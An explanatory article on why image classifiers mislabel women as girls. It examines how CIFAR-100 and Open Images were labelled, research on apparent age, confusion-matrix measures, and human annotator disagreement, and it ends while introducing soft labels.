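# Why image classifiers confuse women with girls: unclear age and gender labels, annotator disagreement and dataset bias

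## Sorting pictures of people into men, women, boys and girls

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns a picture to one category from a fixed list. Some lists include man, woman, boy and girl, and sometimes baby. These categories are much harder for classifiers to tell apart than, say, motorcycles and sunflowers, and classifiers regularly mislabel adult women as girls.

*The Confusion is Real* (Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues, 2026) compared how neural networks (classifiers that learn from examples) and 31 human participants labelled the same pictures. The networks labelled women as girls and girls as women. The participants also labelled girls as women, but they labelled far fewer women as girls. This difference is puzzling because a network learns what a girl is only from labelled examples, so one would expect it to make roughly the same mistakes as people.

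The pictures came from CIFAR-100, a collection of colour photographs of only 32 by 32 pixels, which Krizhevsky describes in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, including baby, boy, girl, man and woman, each with 500 pictures for training and 100 for testing.

### How a classifier gets its categories

A computer stores a picture as a grid of pixels, each with three values between 0 and 255, one each for red, green and blue. A CIFAR-100 picture is therefore 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. There is no obvious way to write rules that turn these numbers into the word "cat", as Krishna (2026) points out in *Image Classification*, a University of Washington lecture, and the same is true of "girl". Programmers instead collect labelled pictures, adjust the program until its answers mostly match the labels, and then test it on new pictures. The finished classifier computes a score for every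 class and outputs the class with the highest score. The decision boundary is the line where the output changes from one class to another.

An image's ground-truth label is the label that the dataset treats as correct. For a photograph of a stranger, it usually records how the person looked to someone who had not checked their date of birth. An "error" in this field is a mismatch with the ground-truth label, whether or not that label is accurate. If a dataset labels a nineteen-year-old "girl" and a classifier answers "woman", the answer counts as an error even though she is an adult.

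Labels also shape what the classifier learns. The simplest program in Krishna's lecture stores every training picture and gives a new picture the label of the stored one most like it, so a single mislabelled picture produces wrong labels for the new pictures closest to it. A neural network doesn't copy the label of a single picture, but it still learns only from pixels and labels, and it can use any feature that predicts the label. Pew Research Center's *The challenges of using machine learning to identify gender in images* gives the example that if every man in the training pictures wears glasses, a model might learn to treat glasses as a strong sign that someone is a man.

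### Two judgements in one word

Merriam-Webster's first definition of "girl" is "a female child from birth to adulthood", so using the label in this sense means deciding both that the person is female and that she is not yet an adult. The four labels thus form a grid of two genders by two age groups. A classifier that labels a woman "man" gets the age group right and the gender wrong. If it labels her "girl", it gets the gender right and the age group wrong, and if it labels her "boy", it gets both wrong. In ordinary training, however, the labels are treated as unrelated categories, so "woman" is no closer to "girl" than to "lamp".

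Annotators can label gender and age separately. *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness* (Schumann, Ricco and colleagues, 2021) relabelled people in Open Images, a Google collection of about nine million pictures, with one label for perceived gender presentation and another for perceived age range. Perceived gender presentation is the gender an observer reads from someone's appearance, which is all a photograph shows a classifier. It need not match the person's identity.

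Age adds another difficulty because sorting people into classes means dividing a continuous range. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* calls this "bucketing" and uses temperature as an example. If everything from 11 to 24 degrees is "temperate", a model treats 13 and 22 degrees as identical. Dividing age at eighteen likewise puts a woman of nineteen in the same class as a woman of seventy, and in a different class from a girl of seventeen who may look just like her.

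Treating eighteen as the start of adulthood is a legal convention. The United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of the Child* defines a child as anyone under eighteen, unless the law that applies to the child grants majority earlier. Legal adulthood, which starts on a particular birthday, is distinct from real age, which is the time since birth. A picture shows only apparent age, which is how old a person looks to an observer, and not real age or legal adulthood.

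Researchers measure apparent age by asking many people to guess. In *Disentangling Model and Human Data Uncertainty in Apparent Facial Age Estimation*, Foitos, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2026) used 7,591 photographs with about 38 guesses each and took the mean guess as the apparent age. They also trained models to predict how much the guesses vary, which estimated an average standard deviation of about 4.2 years across faces of all ages. If guesses follow a bell curve with that spread, about one observer in six would guess that a woman with an apparent age of 22 is under eighteen, and about one in twenty would guess the same of a woman with an apparent age of 25. These shares are probably too high, because in the paper's examples observers agreed more about the age of a young adult than that of a child or an old person. But there is clearly a band of several years in which reasonable people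 will disagree about whether to call someone a "woman" or a "girl".

People's guesses about someone's age can be closer to each other than to the real age. *Asymmetric contextual effects in age perception* reports an average absolute error of 6 to 8 years in studies with large sets of faces, compared with 3 to 4 years in early research. For telling women from girls, the direction of the error matters more than its size, and people usually overestimate the age of young faces. Ganel, Mazuz and colleagues (2026) report in *A new framework for facial age estimation in humans and AIs* that people typically overestimate the age of young adults by about four years and underestimate the age of old adults by about five.

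Davis and Attard‐Johnson (2022), in *Your ID, please*, found the same tendency near the legal age of 18. Their 68 observers overestimated the age of women aged 18 to 21 by about two years when the women wore neither makeup nor a facemask, and by about four years when they wore both. British shops allow for such mistakes through a policy called "Challenge 25", under which staff ask any buyer who looks under 25 for proof of being over 18.

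Overestimating age in this way would lead people to label some girls of sixteen or seventeen as women, while still labelling most women of nineteen or twenty correctly. That fits the human errors, since people mistake girls for women and seldom the reverse. The fit is loose because neither the average from Ganel and colleagues nor the experiment by Davis and Attard‐Johnson concerns anyone under eighteen, and both rely on portraits far sharper than a 32-pixel thumbnail. It also doesn't explain why the networks label women as girls.

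### Reading a confusion matrix

A single accuracy figure will not reveal any of these patterns. As Pew Research Center notes, someone could present a gender classifier as 76% accurate without mentioning that it is right about 93% of men and only 60% of women. A confusion matrix keeps the errors apart. It is a table with a row for every true class, as given by the ground-truth label, and a column for every answer the classifier can give. Some versions contain counts. The version that Fröhlich and colleagues use contains shares, so that each row adds up to 100%. Here is one with invented numbers, in percent, for a classifier that knows only four classes:

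| Ground-truth label | Answer: man | Answer: woman | Answer: boy | Answer: girl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 89 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| woman | 5 | 78 | 1 | 16 |
| boy | 8 | 1 | 79 | 12 |
| girl | 1 | 16 | 11 | 72 |

Correct answers lie on the diagonal. In the row for "woman", the classifier labels 78% of the images "woman" and 16% "girl", so the woman-to-girl error rate is 16%. The girl-to-woman error rate, found in the row for "girl", is also 16%.

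Two comparisons that use the woman-to-girl rate are easy to confuse. Directional asymmetry is the woman-to-girl rate minus the girl-to-woman rate, which here is 16 − 16 = 0 percentage points. The gender gap in child labels is the rate at which the classifier labels women as girls minus the rate at which it labels men as boys, which here is 16 − 5 = 11 percentage points.

So this classifier has a considerable gender gap and no directional asymmetry at all. The opposite is just as possible. The next table puts it, as classifier A, beside two other invented ones:

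| Rates in percent, differences in points | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman-to-girl rate | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Girl-to-woman rate | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| Man-to-boy rate | 5 | 16 | 4 |
| Directional asymmetry | 0 | +12 | −12 |
| Gender gap in child labels | 11 | 0 | 0 |

Classifier B sets the boundary between child and adult at too old an age for both sexes. It labels many adults as children, men as often as women, and rarely labels a girl as a woman. Classifier C sets the boundary at too young an age, and its errors on women and girls lean in the same direction as those of the human participants. Classifiers A and B label the same share of women as girls, but only A labels women as children more readily than men. The woman-to-girl rate alone therefore doesn't show whether a classifier treats women and men differently.

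It is also common for a classifier to mistake one class for another more often than the reverse, and this asymmetry need not have any social meaning. In the example confusion matrix in Google's glossary, which covers three kinds of iris, the model labels 27 of 138 Virginica flowers as Versicolor (20%) but only 7 of 154 Versicolor flowers as Virginica (5%), a difference of 15 percentage points.

Error counts can also look unbalanced when error rates are equal. On a test set of 1,000 women and 100 girls, classifier A's rates would put 160 women in the girl class and 16 girls in the woman class, a tenfold difference in counts. CIFAR-100 avoids this problem because every class has the same number of test images, but that number is only 100. At a true rate of 16%, a measured rate has a standard error of nearly 4 percentage points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error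 of about 5. A difference of three or four points on that test set would therefore be very weak evidence of a real asymmetry.

There are three main proposals for why classifiers label women as girls. The first is that people use the word "girl" loosely. Schumann and colleagues observe that English speakers may call a female of any age a "girl", whereas "boy" typically means a child or an adolescent. Fröhlich and colleagues point to clothing. Many of the CIFAR-100 pictures of women show them in bikinis, and a network that has learned to identify women by their bikinis may label fully dressed women as girls. The third proposal is that most women in online images may be young, which would make the people in pictures labelled "woman" and "girl" look similar in age.

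## What "woman" and "girl" mean in image datasets

Loose use of the word "girl" can mislead a classifier only if it gets into the training labels, which depends on how those labels were collected. CIFAR-100 and Open Images were built in very different ways, but no one asked the annotators of either dataset how old the people in the pictures looked.

### CIFAR-100: search results filtered by students

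CIFAR-100 is a small, cleaned-up part of Tiny Images, a collection that researchers at MIT and New York University put together over six months. According to *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images* (Krizhevsky, 2009), they used search engines including Google, Flickr and AltaVista to find pictures for the non-abstract nouns in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. They kept roughly the first 3,000 results per noun and shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels. Each of the 80 million pictures had its search word as a provisional label, and Krizhevsky calls these labels "extremely unreliable".

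To get better labels, Krizhevsky paid students to check some of the pictures. Each student received a class and looked through all the search results for its name and for more specific words, such as "ocean liner" and "frigate" for "ship", rejecting pictures that didn't belong. Krizhevsky describes this procedure for CIFAR-10, a sister dataset without any people classes, and says the method for CIFAR-100 was identical.

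The main test on the instruction sheet was whether the student would be "quite likely to say the category name" when asked for a single basic category for the main object. This test depends on the student's vocabulary, so a student who would naturally call a 22-year-old woman a girl followed it correctly by keeping her picture in "girl".

Other instructions favoured a stricter reading. Krizhevsky told students that including a wrong picture was worse than leaving out a right one, and that if a word had two meanings, as "mouse" does, they should keep only pictures of the main one. A student who thought of "child" and "young woman" as two meanings of "girl" would presumably have kept only the children. But the sheet has no instructions about people's ages. The class list narrows some classes, for example by excluding trout, flatfish and salmon from "ordinary fish", but it has no such note for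 baby, boy, girl, man or woman.

Students could reject pictures but not add any, so the class "girl" could contain only pictures that search engines had returned for "girl" and related words. If those results were mostly young women, a student who needed 600 pictures out of about 3,000 had mostly young women to choose from. Students also judged one class at a time, so someone checking the "girl" pictures had to decide whether "girl" fitted, not whether "woman" fitted better. Both words fit many pictures of 20-year-olds, so such a picture could pass in either class, depending on which search had returned it.

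The two classes may have drawn on the same search results. WordNet treats "girl", in the sense of a young woman, as a kind of woman. If the students' lists of more specific words followed the same hierarchy, the student in charge of "woman" also looked through the results for "girl". Krizhevsky checked every label himself, but checking for mistakes wouldn't remove a picture that fit both labels equally well.

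If the "girl" class contains adults, that would partly explain why people and networks make different errors. People who see a young woman with the ground-truth label "girl" will tend to answer "woman", which counts as a girl-to-woman error. A network trained on such pictures will learn that adults can be labelled "girl", and may then label other women as girls. That would match the pattern Fröhlich and colleagues found, but this explanation is a conjecture. It depends on how many adults the "girl" class contains, which nobody can tell from the labels.

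### Open Images: labels proposed by a classifier

Google's Open Images team collected pictures from Flickr without searching for class names, so the word "girl" did not affect which pictures were included. The team introduced the word later, when it labelled the pictures (Kuznetsova, Rom et al., 2018, *The Open Images Dataset V4*).

Nobody can check nine million pictures against nearly 20,000 classes by hand, so the team used classifiers trained on an internal Google dataset with noisy labels to propose labels. Human annotators then confirmed or rejected each one. If no classifier proposed "woman" for a picture, no annotator checked for that label, and the dataset does not record whether a woman is present.

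Crowd workers voted in groups of seven. Google's own trained annotators voted in groups of three on classes the team considered difficult, such as "ginger beer", and worked alone on easy ones. The easy classes included all 600 for which the team also wanted bounding boxes (rectangles that show where an object is in a picture), and "woman" and "girl" were among these. Google's annotators handled about 80% of the labels for the training images and almost all of those for the test images, so in most cases one person decided whether a picture contained a girl.

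Annotators then drew the boxes. The team dropped a general label whenever a picture also had a more specific one, so that a zebra would not get one box for "zebra" and another for "animal". In this hierarchy, "person" is a general label, with "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl" below it.

This rule works well for zebras but badly for people. Suppose a training picture shows a child and a 20-year-old woman, and annotators have confirmed "person" and "girl", but no classifier proposed "woman". The team drops "person" and asks an annotator to draw boxes around girls, so the 20-year-old gets a box only if the annotator would call her a girl. Schumann and Ricco (2021) write in *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations in the Open Images Extended* that the outcome depended on how old the annotator thought she was and on "their cultural understanding of the concept of girl". For validation and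 test pictures, the team had annotators draw boxes for every confirmed label first, and deleted a general box only if it nearly coincided with a specific one, so a woman without a "girl" box would have kept her "person" box.

### The missing boxes

Schumann and colleagues found many pictures in which this had gone wrong. In one, an annotator had rejected "girl" and no classifier had proposed "woman", so the woman in the picture got no box, although the man did. In another, an annotator had confirmed "girl", but whoever drew the boxes thought the word applied to only two of several people of similar age.

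To see how common such gaps were, the team took 100,000 random pictures with at least one confirmed person label and had annotators draw a box around every person. The annotators added boxes to 30,474 of the pictures. The share was 33% for training pictures and 24% for validation and test pictures, as expected given the more careful procedure used for validation and test.

Disagreements about age led to missing boxes more often in pictures with "girl" or "woman" boxes than in those with "boy" or "man" boxes. Schumann and colleagues suggest that this may be because "girl" is used more loosely.

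They also measured which kinds of people went with missing boxes, using a statistic called normalised pointwise mutual information (nPMI). It compares how often two things occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(x, y) = ln [ p(x, y) / ( p(x) · p(y) ) ]

nPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) / ( −ln p(x, y) )

Here p(x) is the share of pictures with feature x, and p(x, y) is the share with both x and y. The nPMI is 0 if x and y are unrelated, 1 if they only occur together, and negative if they occur together less often than by chance. For each kind of person, the team calculated the nPMI with "a box was missing" and subtracted the nPMI with "no box was missing".

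An invented example shows the scale. Of 100 pictures, 30 lack a box, 40 show someone feminine, and 18 do both. Only 12 would be expected to do both by chance, so the nPMI is ln(0.18 / 0.12) / (−ln 0.18), or about 0.24. Of the other 70 pictures, 22 show someone feminine, compared with 28 expected by chance, which gives an nPMI of about −0.16. The difference between the two values is 0.40. It corresponds here to 45% of the pictures with a feminine person lacking a box, compared with 20% of the pictures without one.

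The real differences were as follows:

| Attribute | Annotators' choice | Difference in nPMI |
|---|---|---|
| Gender presentation | feminine | 0.365 |
| Gender presentation | masculine | 0.251 |
| Gender presentation | unknown | 0.458 |
| Age range | young | 0.236 |
| Age range | middle | 0.156 |
| Age range | older | 0.155 |
| Age range | unknown | 0.453 |

All of them are positive, probably because a crowded picture is more likely both to contain any given kind of person and to lack a box. The gap between feminine and masculine is more interesting, and the box counts differ in the same direction. In the training pictures, the number of boxes for feminine people rose by 22%, from 67,979 to 83,004, and the number for masculine people by 11%, from 127,468 to 141,300. Some of the increase may come from old "person" boxes to which the new annotators assigned a gender.

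The original annotators missed women and girls more often. The evidence that the word "girl" caused this is weaker, and Schumann and colleagues say only that it is possible. Their statistics treat gender and age separately, so a missed elderly woman counts the same as a missed 19-year-old. Annotators could also have missed women for reasons unrelated to the word. In one of the paper's examples, a woman in military uniform has no box, which the researchers connect with the fact that most American military personnel are men. A better test would count the missed people who were both feminine and close to the boundary between child and adult.

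### Separating age from gender

The new annotations, called MIAP (More Inclusive Annotations for People), reverse the order of the questions. Annotators first draw a box around every person, then choose a perceived gender presentation (predominantly feminine, predominantly masculine or unknown) and a perceived age range (young, middle, older or unknown).

Under this scheme, annotators don't have to decide who counts as a "girl". They apply the same word, "young", to both sexes, so if they still marked more women than men as young, the unequal usage of "girl" and "boy" could not be the direct cause. But they learned the age ranges from example pictures, so "young" doesn't necessarily mean under eighteen, and a woman of 25 and a woman of 50 may both be "middle". *Open Images Extended*, the dataset's data card (Schumann, Ricco and colleagues, 2021), reports that 51.4% of the boxes are "middle",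 6.3% "young" and 2.0% "older". All the annotators were based in India, while a disproportionate number of the pictures come from North America and Europe, so their impressions of age may differ from those of people who live where the pictures were taken.

Annotators could choose "unknown" instead of guessing, and they did so for the age of 40.2% of the people. An annotator may choose it because they can't see the person properly, or because they can see a young woman clearly but don't know which age range she belongs in. The first reason is probably much more common, since almost half of the boxes with both attributes unknown take up less than 1% of the picture, compared with 17.2% of the boxes with both attributes known.

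Annotators who could form an impression but were unsure between two ranges had to choose the older one. This makes borderline labels more consistent but also skews them older. A sixteen-year-old girl who might pass for an adult is labeled "middle". If a classifier then labels her "girl", it is right about her real age, but a researcher who treats the annotators' labels as ground truth will record a woman-to-girl error. The rule therefore tends to raise the measured woman-to-girl rate and lower the girl-to-woman rate, even if the classifier has no such tendency.

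Kireev, Meier and colleagues (2025) settled doubtful cases differently in *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild*. Their two annotators marked a picture "Child" if they thought it more likely than not that someone in it was under eighteen, judging only by apparent age. A doubtful picture could therefore be labelled either way, and after discussion the annotators still disagreed on only 63 of 10,000 pictures. But the label applies to the whole picture and doesn't record gender, so it can't show whether a classifier mistakes women for children more often than it does men.

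Google also withheld the gender that MIAP annotators had recorded for people marked "young". The released data lists them all as "unknown", to guard against people using the dataset to build gender or age classifiers, which its makers forbid. Of the comparisons in the previous section, researchers can still use MIAP to measure the gender gap in child labels, which requires only adults of known gender, but they can't measure directional asymmetry, which also requires knowing which children are girls.

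Some researchers don't distinguish between women and girls. *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (2021) tests a way of inferring gender from captions that counts "girl", "woman", "lady" and "female" equally as signs that a picture shows a female. This is reasonable for a study of gender, but it hides any confusion between women and girls. The inferred gender labels also turned out to be highly imperfect.

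### How people use "girl" and "boy"

In dictionaries, "girl" can mean an adult as well as a child. Merriam-Webster lists both a female child and "a young woman" as ordinary meanings, and marks another, a woman of any age, as sometimes offensive. Open English WordNet, a current version of the database behind Tiny Images, groups one sense of "girl" with "young woman" and "young lady", and has a separate sense for "female child".

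Merriam-Webster has no corresponding sense of "a young man" under "boy". Its adult senses are narrower: an immature male, "the boys at the office", a close male friend in American slang, and a deeply offensive way to address a Black man. Dictionary.com also includes a grown man under "boy", but as an informal use, especially when the speaker refers to him familiarly. So English speakers use both words for adults, but "girl", unlike "boy", can neutrally describe a young adult the speaker doesn't know. Annotators need that kind of description when they label photographs of strangers. However, dictionaries don't show how often people use "girl" this way.

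Studies in which people name or describe pictures come closer to the annotator's task, and they have found that people mention gender more readily for women. In *Gender bias in visual categorization*, Goh, Li and colleagues (2026) showed people pictures of objects along with one man and one woman, and asked them to name any category that fitted. People were more likely to give a gender for the woman, so they might call Leonardo DiCaprio an actor and Angelina Jolie a woman. The same happened with stock photographs of strangers and with AI-generated pictures that were identical except for gender, so differences between the photographs can't be the whole explanation. Bhargava and Forsyth (2019) found a similar pattern in *Exposing and Correcting the Gender Bias in Image Captioning Datasets and Models*. Caption writers for COCO, a widely used set of Flickr photographs, chose gender-neutral words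 more often for males than for females.

This matters for age because the everyday English nouns for gender also indicate an age group. Calling a man a "surfer" doesn't indicate whether he is an adult, but someone who describes a female surfer by her gender instead usually has to choose "woman" or "girl". Even if people used "girl" and "boy" in exactly the same way, they would make this choice more often for females, and so have more chances to get it wrong.

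Harrison, Gualdoni and Boleda measured this habit in photographs of sport, using the ManyNames dataset. According to *The Impact of Familiarity on Naming Variation* (2023), the dataset's makers drew a box around one object in each of 25,000 photographs and asked 36 crowd workers for the first name that came to mind. *Naming, Describing, and Quantifying Visual Objects in Humans and LLMs* (2024) reports that more than 90% of the objects received more than one name, and that the average was 5.7.

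*Run Like a Girl! Sport-Related Gender Bias in Language and Vision* (Harrison, Gualdoni and Boleda, 2023) examines photographs for which people had given both a sporting name, such as "skier", and "man", "woman", "boy" or "girl". Sporting names made up 46% of these answers for males and 35% for females. For example, sixteen people called one female surfer a "woman" and fourteen called her a "surfer", while twenty-four people called one male surfer a "surfer", six called him a "man" and two called him a "boy". A neural network trained on the answers reproduced the difference, giving sporting names an average weight of 48.5% for males and 36.6% for females in 89 test photographs.

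None of this shows that people call adult women "girls" more often than they call adult men "boys". *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (Wang, Barocas and colleagues, 2022) is more relevant, but it doesn't settle the question because it didn't count how often captions call men in general "boys". Wang and colleagues searched the human-written captions of 17,360 COCO photographs for four kinds of demeaning description: calling women "girls", calling Black men "boys", calling Black people animals, and wrongly mentioning a weapon in a picture of a Black person. They found 178 captions with at least one of these, most commonly "girls" for women, but give no separate number for it. They also point out that COCO has far fewer pictures of Black people than of women, which could account for the ranking.

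ManyNames looks like a good place to make the comparison, since so many people named each picture. Harrison and colleagues give the shares of the four words both there and in VisualGenome, the larger dataset from which its photographs come. From their figures one can work out how often a gendered label was the child's word:

| Share of labels | VisualGenome | ManyNames |
|---|---|---|
| "Girl" out of all "girl" and "woman" labels | 21% | 17% |
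| "Boy" out of all "boy" and "man" labels | 12% | 28% |

In VisualGenome, "girl" makes up a larger share of the labels for females than "boy" does of the labels for males, while in ManyNames the reverse is true. The difference probably has more to do with the choice of photographs than with language. ManyNames capped the number of pictures per category, which removed a large part of the pictures of men and so made boys a bigger share of the males. VisualGenome has no such cap, but its result is also weak evidence that "girl" is used loosely. "Girl" is slightly rarer there than "boy" (7.0% of the labels compared with 8.1%), and its share among females is high mainly because the dataset has less than half as many women as men.

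The published figures don't include anyone's age, so a "girl" label may refer to a child of eight or a woman of 25, and the same goes for "boy". Researchers would have to collect separate estimates of how old each person looks before they could check whether people say "girl" for a woman who looks 22 more often than they say "boy" for a man who looks 22.

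## How far human annotators disagree

If there is no clear line between women and girls, different people should often label the same picture differently, and one person who sees it twice may label it differently each time. Fröhlich and colleagues looked for both kinds of disagreement in the CIFAR-100 pictures of people.

### Showing people the same picture twice

The 31 participants, 17 men and 14 women aged 21 to 66, all filled in the same five questionnaires. Each questionnaire had 100 questions, each asking whether a picture showed a man, woman, boy, girl or baby. About a third of the 500 questions repeated a picture from another questionnaire, so the 15,500 answers covered roughly 330 different pictures.

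Participants confused boys, girls and babies with one another. A toddler can pass for any of the three, and in such a small picture the only clue to a child's gender may be a stereotypical one, like the colour of a shirt. Other disagreements had little to do with age. One picture with the ground-truth label "man" shows a man holding a baby, and participants often answered "baby". Some also mistook one of the women for a man.

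When participants saw a picture again, they gave the same answer 83% of the time. Fröhlich and colleagues considered whether the other 17% were accidental clicks, but participants found at most two of these per 100 pictures in their own answers. A 2% rate would explain about 4 of the 17 percentage points, because an accidental click in either answer can make the two differ. Fröhlich and colleagues conclude that the pictures themselves are ambiguous. That is probably right for most of the remaining 13 points, although people can only report the mistakes they notice, and a bored participant may choose a label deliberately but without much thought.

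An average of 83% could come about in different ways. If participants were certain about two thirds of the pictures and guessed between two labels for the rest, they would repeat their answers 2/3 × 100% + 1/3 × 50% = 83% of the time. If they instead had a 90% chance of choosing one label and a 10% chance of choosing another for every picture, the figure would be almost the same: 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. But then about 18% of participants would change their answer for any given picture, and for some pictures the real share was far higher. Fröhlich and colleagues give two examples. The numbers of people in brackets follow from their percentages:

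| Ground-truth label | Correct the first time | Correct the second time | Changed their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| boy | 42% (13) | 61% (19) | 71% (22) |
| girl | 39% (12) | 23% (7) | 48% (15) |

Participants labelled the boy "boy", "girl" or "woman". Someone picking one of three labels at random each time would change their answer 67% of the time, so as a group the participants were no more consistent than random guessing. The rise from 42% to 61% therefore doesn't mean they had learned to recognise him.

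The 31 annotators labelled the girl "boy", "girl" or "baby", and 16 gave the same answer twice. Only seven answered "girl" the second time, so at least nine must have given the same wrong answer both times. They seem to have had a settled opinion that differed from the ground-truth label.

### Disagreement and inconsistency

A single round of labelling can't distinguish disagreement between annotators from inconsistency within each annotator. Suppose six out of ten annotators label a picture "woman" and four label it "girl". All ten might be unsure, each with a 60% chance of answering "woman" on any given day. Or they might use the words differently, so that six would always say "woman" and four would always say "girl". If the same annotators labelled the picture again, each would have a 48% chance (2 × 0.6 × 0.4) of giving a different answer in the first case, and none would in the second.

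The two cases also have different causes. *Is a picture of a bird a bird?* (Parrish, Hao and colleagues, 2024) lists ambiguous pictures and annotators' backgrounds as separate sources of disagreement. A blurred picture would mostly make people's answers inconsistent, while annotators who used the word "girl" loosely would consistently disagree with the others. Inconsistency is enough to explain the answers for the boy. The answers for the girl also showed some stable disagreement, but some participants thought she looked like a baby, so we can learn little from her picture about where people draw the line between girls and women.

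Fröhlich and colleagues don't report how often two different participants gave the same answer. Comparing that figure with the 83% would help separate the two causes across all the pictures. If it were also about 83%, inconsistency would account for nearly all the disagreement, and if it were much lower, people would have to differ in how they see the pictures or use the words.

### What paid workers called the training pictures

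Fröhlich and colleagues used only pictures they had kept out of the networks' training. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) collected new labels for the 50,000 training pictures, creating a dataset called CIFAR-100N. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to label the pictures, with one worker per picture. The worker first chose one of 20 groups, such as "people" or "fish", and then a class within that group.

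The workers' labels differ from the original, ground-truth labels for 40.2% of the pictures, a disagreement researchers call label noise. The worker chose the wrong group for 25.6% of the pictures, and the right group but the wrong class within it for about 15%, such as "girl" for a woman.

These figures cover all 100 classes, including many that most people can't tell apart. For shrews and pine trees, the workers' most common answer was wrong. The rate for images of people may be quite different.

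A label that differs from the original also isn't always a mistake. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* (2021) found errors in the original labels of several well-known datasets, including a crab labelled "lobster" in CIFAR-100. Other pictures fit two labels equally well. Wei and colleagues found that the most frequent case was a man holding a flatfish. The original label is usually "flatfish", but workers tended to answer "man".

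This helps to explain why workers chose "man" at least 750 times, although only 500 pictures have that label. At least 250 of those answers must have been for pictures from other classes, but some of those pictures do show men with fish.

Wei and colleagues also list "boy", "baby", "girl" and "man" as labels that workers mixed up. The absence of "woman" probably means little, because the list comes from a chart of the three most common wrong answers for selected classes. It may be the class "boy" followed by its three most common wrong answers.

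The most important rates here are how often workers labelled women as girls and girls as women. Wei and colleagues calculated a transition matrix, in effect a confusion matrix for the workers, but published it only as a grid of coloured squares, without numbers.

Anyone could work out the two rates from the public data by counting how many of the 500 women in the training set have the new label "girl", and how many of the 500 girls have the new label "woman". According to the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, each training picture comes with its original label, the worker's label, an ID for the worker and the time the worker took. The catalogue's first version matched labels to the wrong pictures, so the count should use version 1.0.1. With 500 pictures per class instead of the 100 in the test set, the rates would be much more precise. Wei and colleagues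 do not give these rates, and neither does the TensorFlow catalogue.

### Careless work and tiny pictures

The workers had reasons to hurry. They earned seven cents for each task of five pictures, had six minutes to finish it, and received a bonus if they completed more tasks than average. On average, they took less than 90 seconds per task, or under 18 seconds per picture.

Comparing two sets of labels for CIFAR-10, the sister dataset with ten classes such as "cat" and "truck", helps show how much working conditions matter. Wei and colleagues collected one set, CIFAR-10N, in much the same way as CIFAR-100N. For the other, CIFAR-10H, described in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) had 2,571 people label 200 pictures each. These participants were trained first and had no time limit. Every 20 pictures they saw an obvious one as an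 attention check, and the researchers excluded anyone who got fewer than 75% of these right.

| | CIFAR-10H | CIFAR-10N | CIFAR-100N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Labels per picture | about 51 | 3 | 1 |
| Average time per picture | 4.5 seconds | 4.7 seconds | under 18 seconds |
| Base pay per 100 pictures | $0.75 | $0.30 | $1.40 |
| Attention checks | yes | no | no |
| Labels that differ from the originals | about 5% | about 18% | 40.2% |

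CIFAR-10H and CIFAR-10N have the same classes and equally small pictures, yet CIFAR-10N has more than three times as much label noise. Carelessness is a more likely reason than speed, since people spent almost the same time on each picture in both datasets. Wei and colleagues divided the CIFAR-10 pictures at random into ten batches, and the share of wrong labels ranged from about 13% in the best batch to between 23% and 28% in the worst. Random batches should be about equally difficult, so the difference must have come from the workers. Wei and colleagues suspect that some workers submitted bad answers on purpose.

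Carelessness probably explains part of the 40.2% in CIFAR-100N as well, but there is a sign that it doesn't explain all of it. Careless workers make different mistakes, many of which a majority vote should remove. In CIFAR-10N, a vote among three workers cut the share of wrong labels from about 18% to 9%. Voting helped less when Wei and colleagues tried it on some CIFAR-100 pictures, which suggests that workers more often made the same mistakes. It may also have helped less because three workers choosing among 100 classes more often give three different answers, which leaves no majority.

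The participants in Fröhlich and colleagues' study were probably less careless. Many spread the questionnaires over several days, and they still changed 17% of their answers.

The small size of the pictures must account for some of this. Wei and colleagues enlarged them to 96 by 96 pixels for their workers, but enlarging a picture adds no detail. Peterson and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 partly because its pictures are small, since people make few mistakes with sharp pictures when the categories don't overlap. But "girl" and "woman" overlap in ordinary English. A sharper photograph would help an annotator see whether a toddler is a boy or a girl, or whether someone looks 12 or 30, but it wouldn't settle which word to use for someone who looks 19.

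### Disagreement in larger photographs

The captioned photographs in COCO are much larger than CIFAR-100 pictures. *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* selected 28,315 people from them, each in a box of at least 5,500 pixels, more than five times the size of a whole CIFAR-100 picture. Three workers labelled each person "male", "female" or "unsure". The workers earned $10 an hour and had to have a good record, and every task included test pictures.

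Under these conditions, outright contradictions were rare. Only 2.2% of the people ended up without an agreed label. But the agreed label for another 26.6% was "unsure", and many of these people would probably have received contradictory labels if the workers had had to choose a gender.

Contradictory labels were most common for children, for people with hidden faces, and for people who didn't fit gender stereotypes, such as women with short hair. Better pictures and more careful workers therefore remove much of the disagreement about gender, but less of it for children. Two workers of the same gender disagreed about as much as a man and a woman did (0.109 and 0.112 on the study's scale). The workers didn't label age, so a woman and a girl would both have been labelled "female".

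COCO's caption writers choose their own words, so their captions sometimes show disagreement about age too. *Exposing and Correcting the Gender Bias in Image Captioning Datasets and Models* includes a photograph of someone asleep under a blanket. Of the five caption writers, two called the person a "woman", two a "child" and one a "girl". In captions for a photograph of a child in school uniform, two writers used "boy", two "girl" and one "child".

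In the thesis, Bhargava counted 615 training photographs that each showed one person, whom some captions described as male and others as female. In about 8,000 other photographs, all five captions gave the same gender. In 77 photographs, four captions described the person as female and one as male. The reverse happened in only 47, even though COCO has far more photographs of males. Assuming that the majority was right, caption writers were more likely to mistake a female for a male than the reverse. If the Mechanical Turk workers also tended to assume that an unclear figure was male, that would be another reason for the many "man" labels in CIFAR-100N.

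### Keeping the disagreement in the label

Datasets usually keep only one answer per picture, called a hard label. If 30 of 50 annotators say "woman", 18 say "girl" and 2 say "man", the hard label is "woman", and a network trained on it gets no information about the disagreement. A soft label records the share of annotators who gave each answer, which here is 0.60 for "woman", 0.36 for "girl" and 0.04 for "man".

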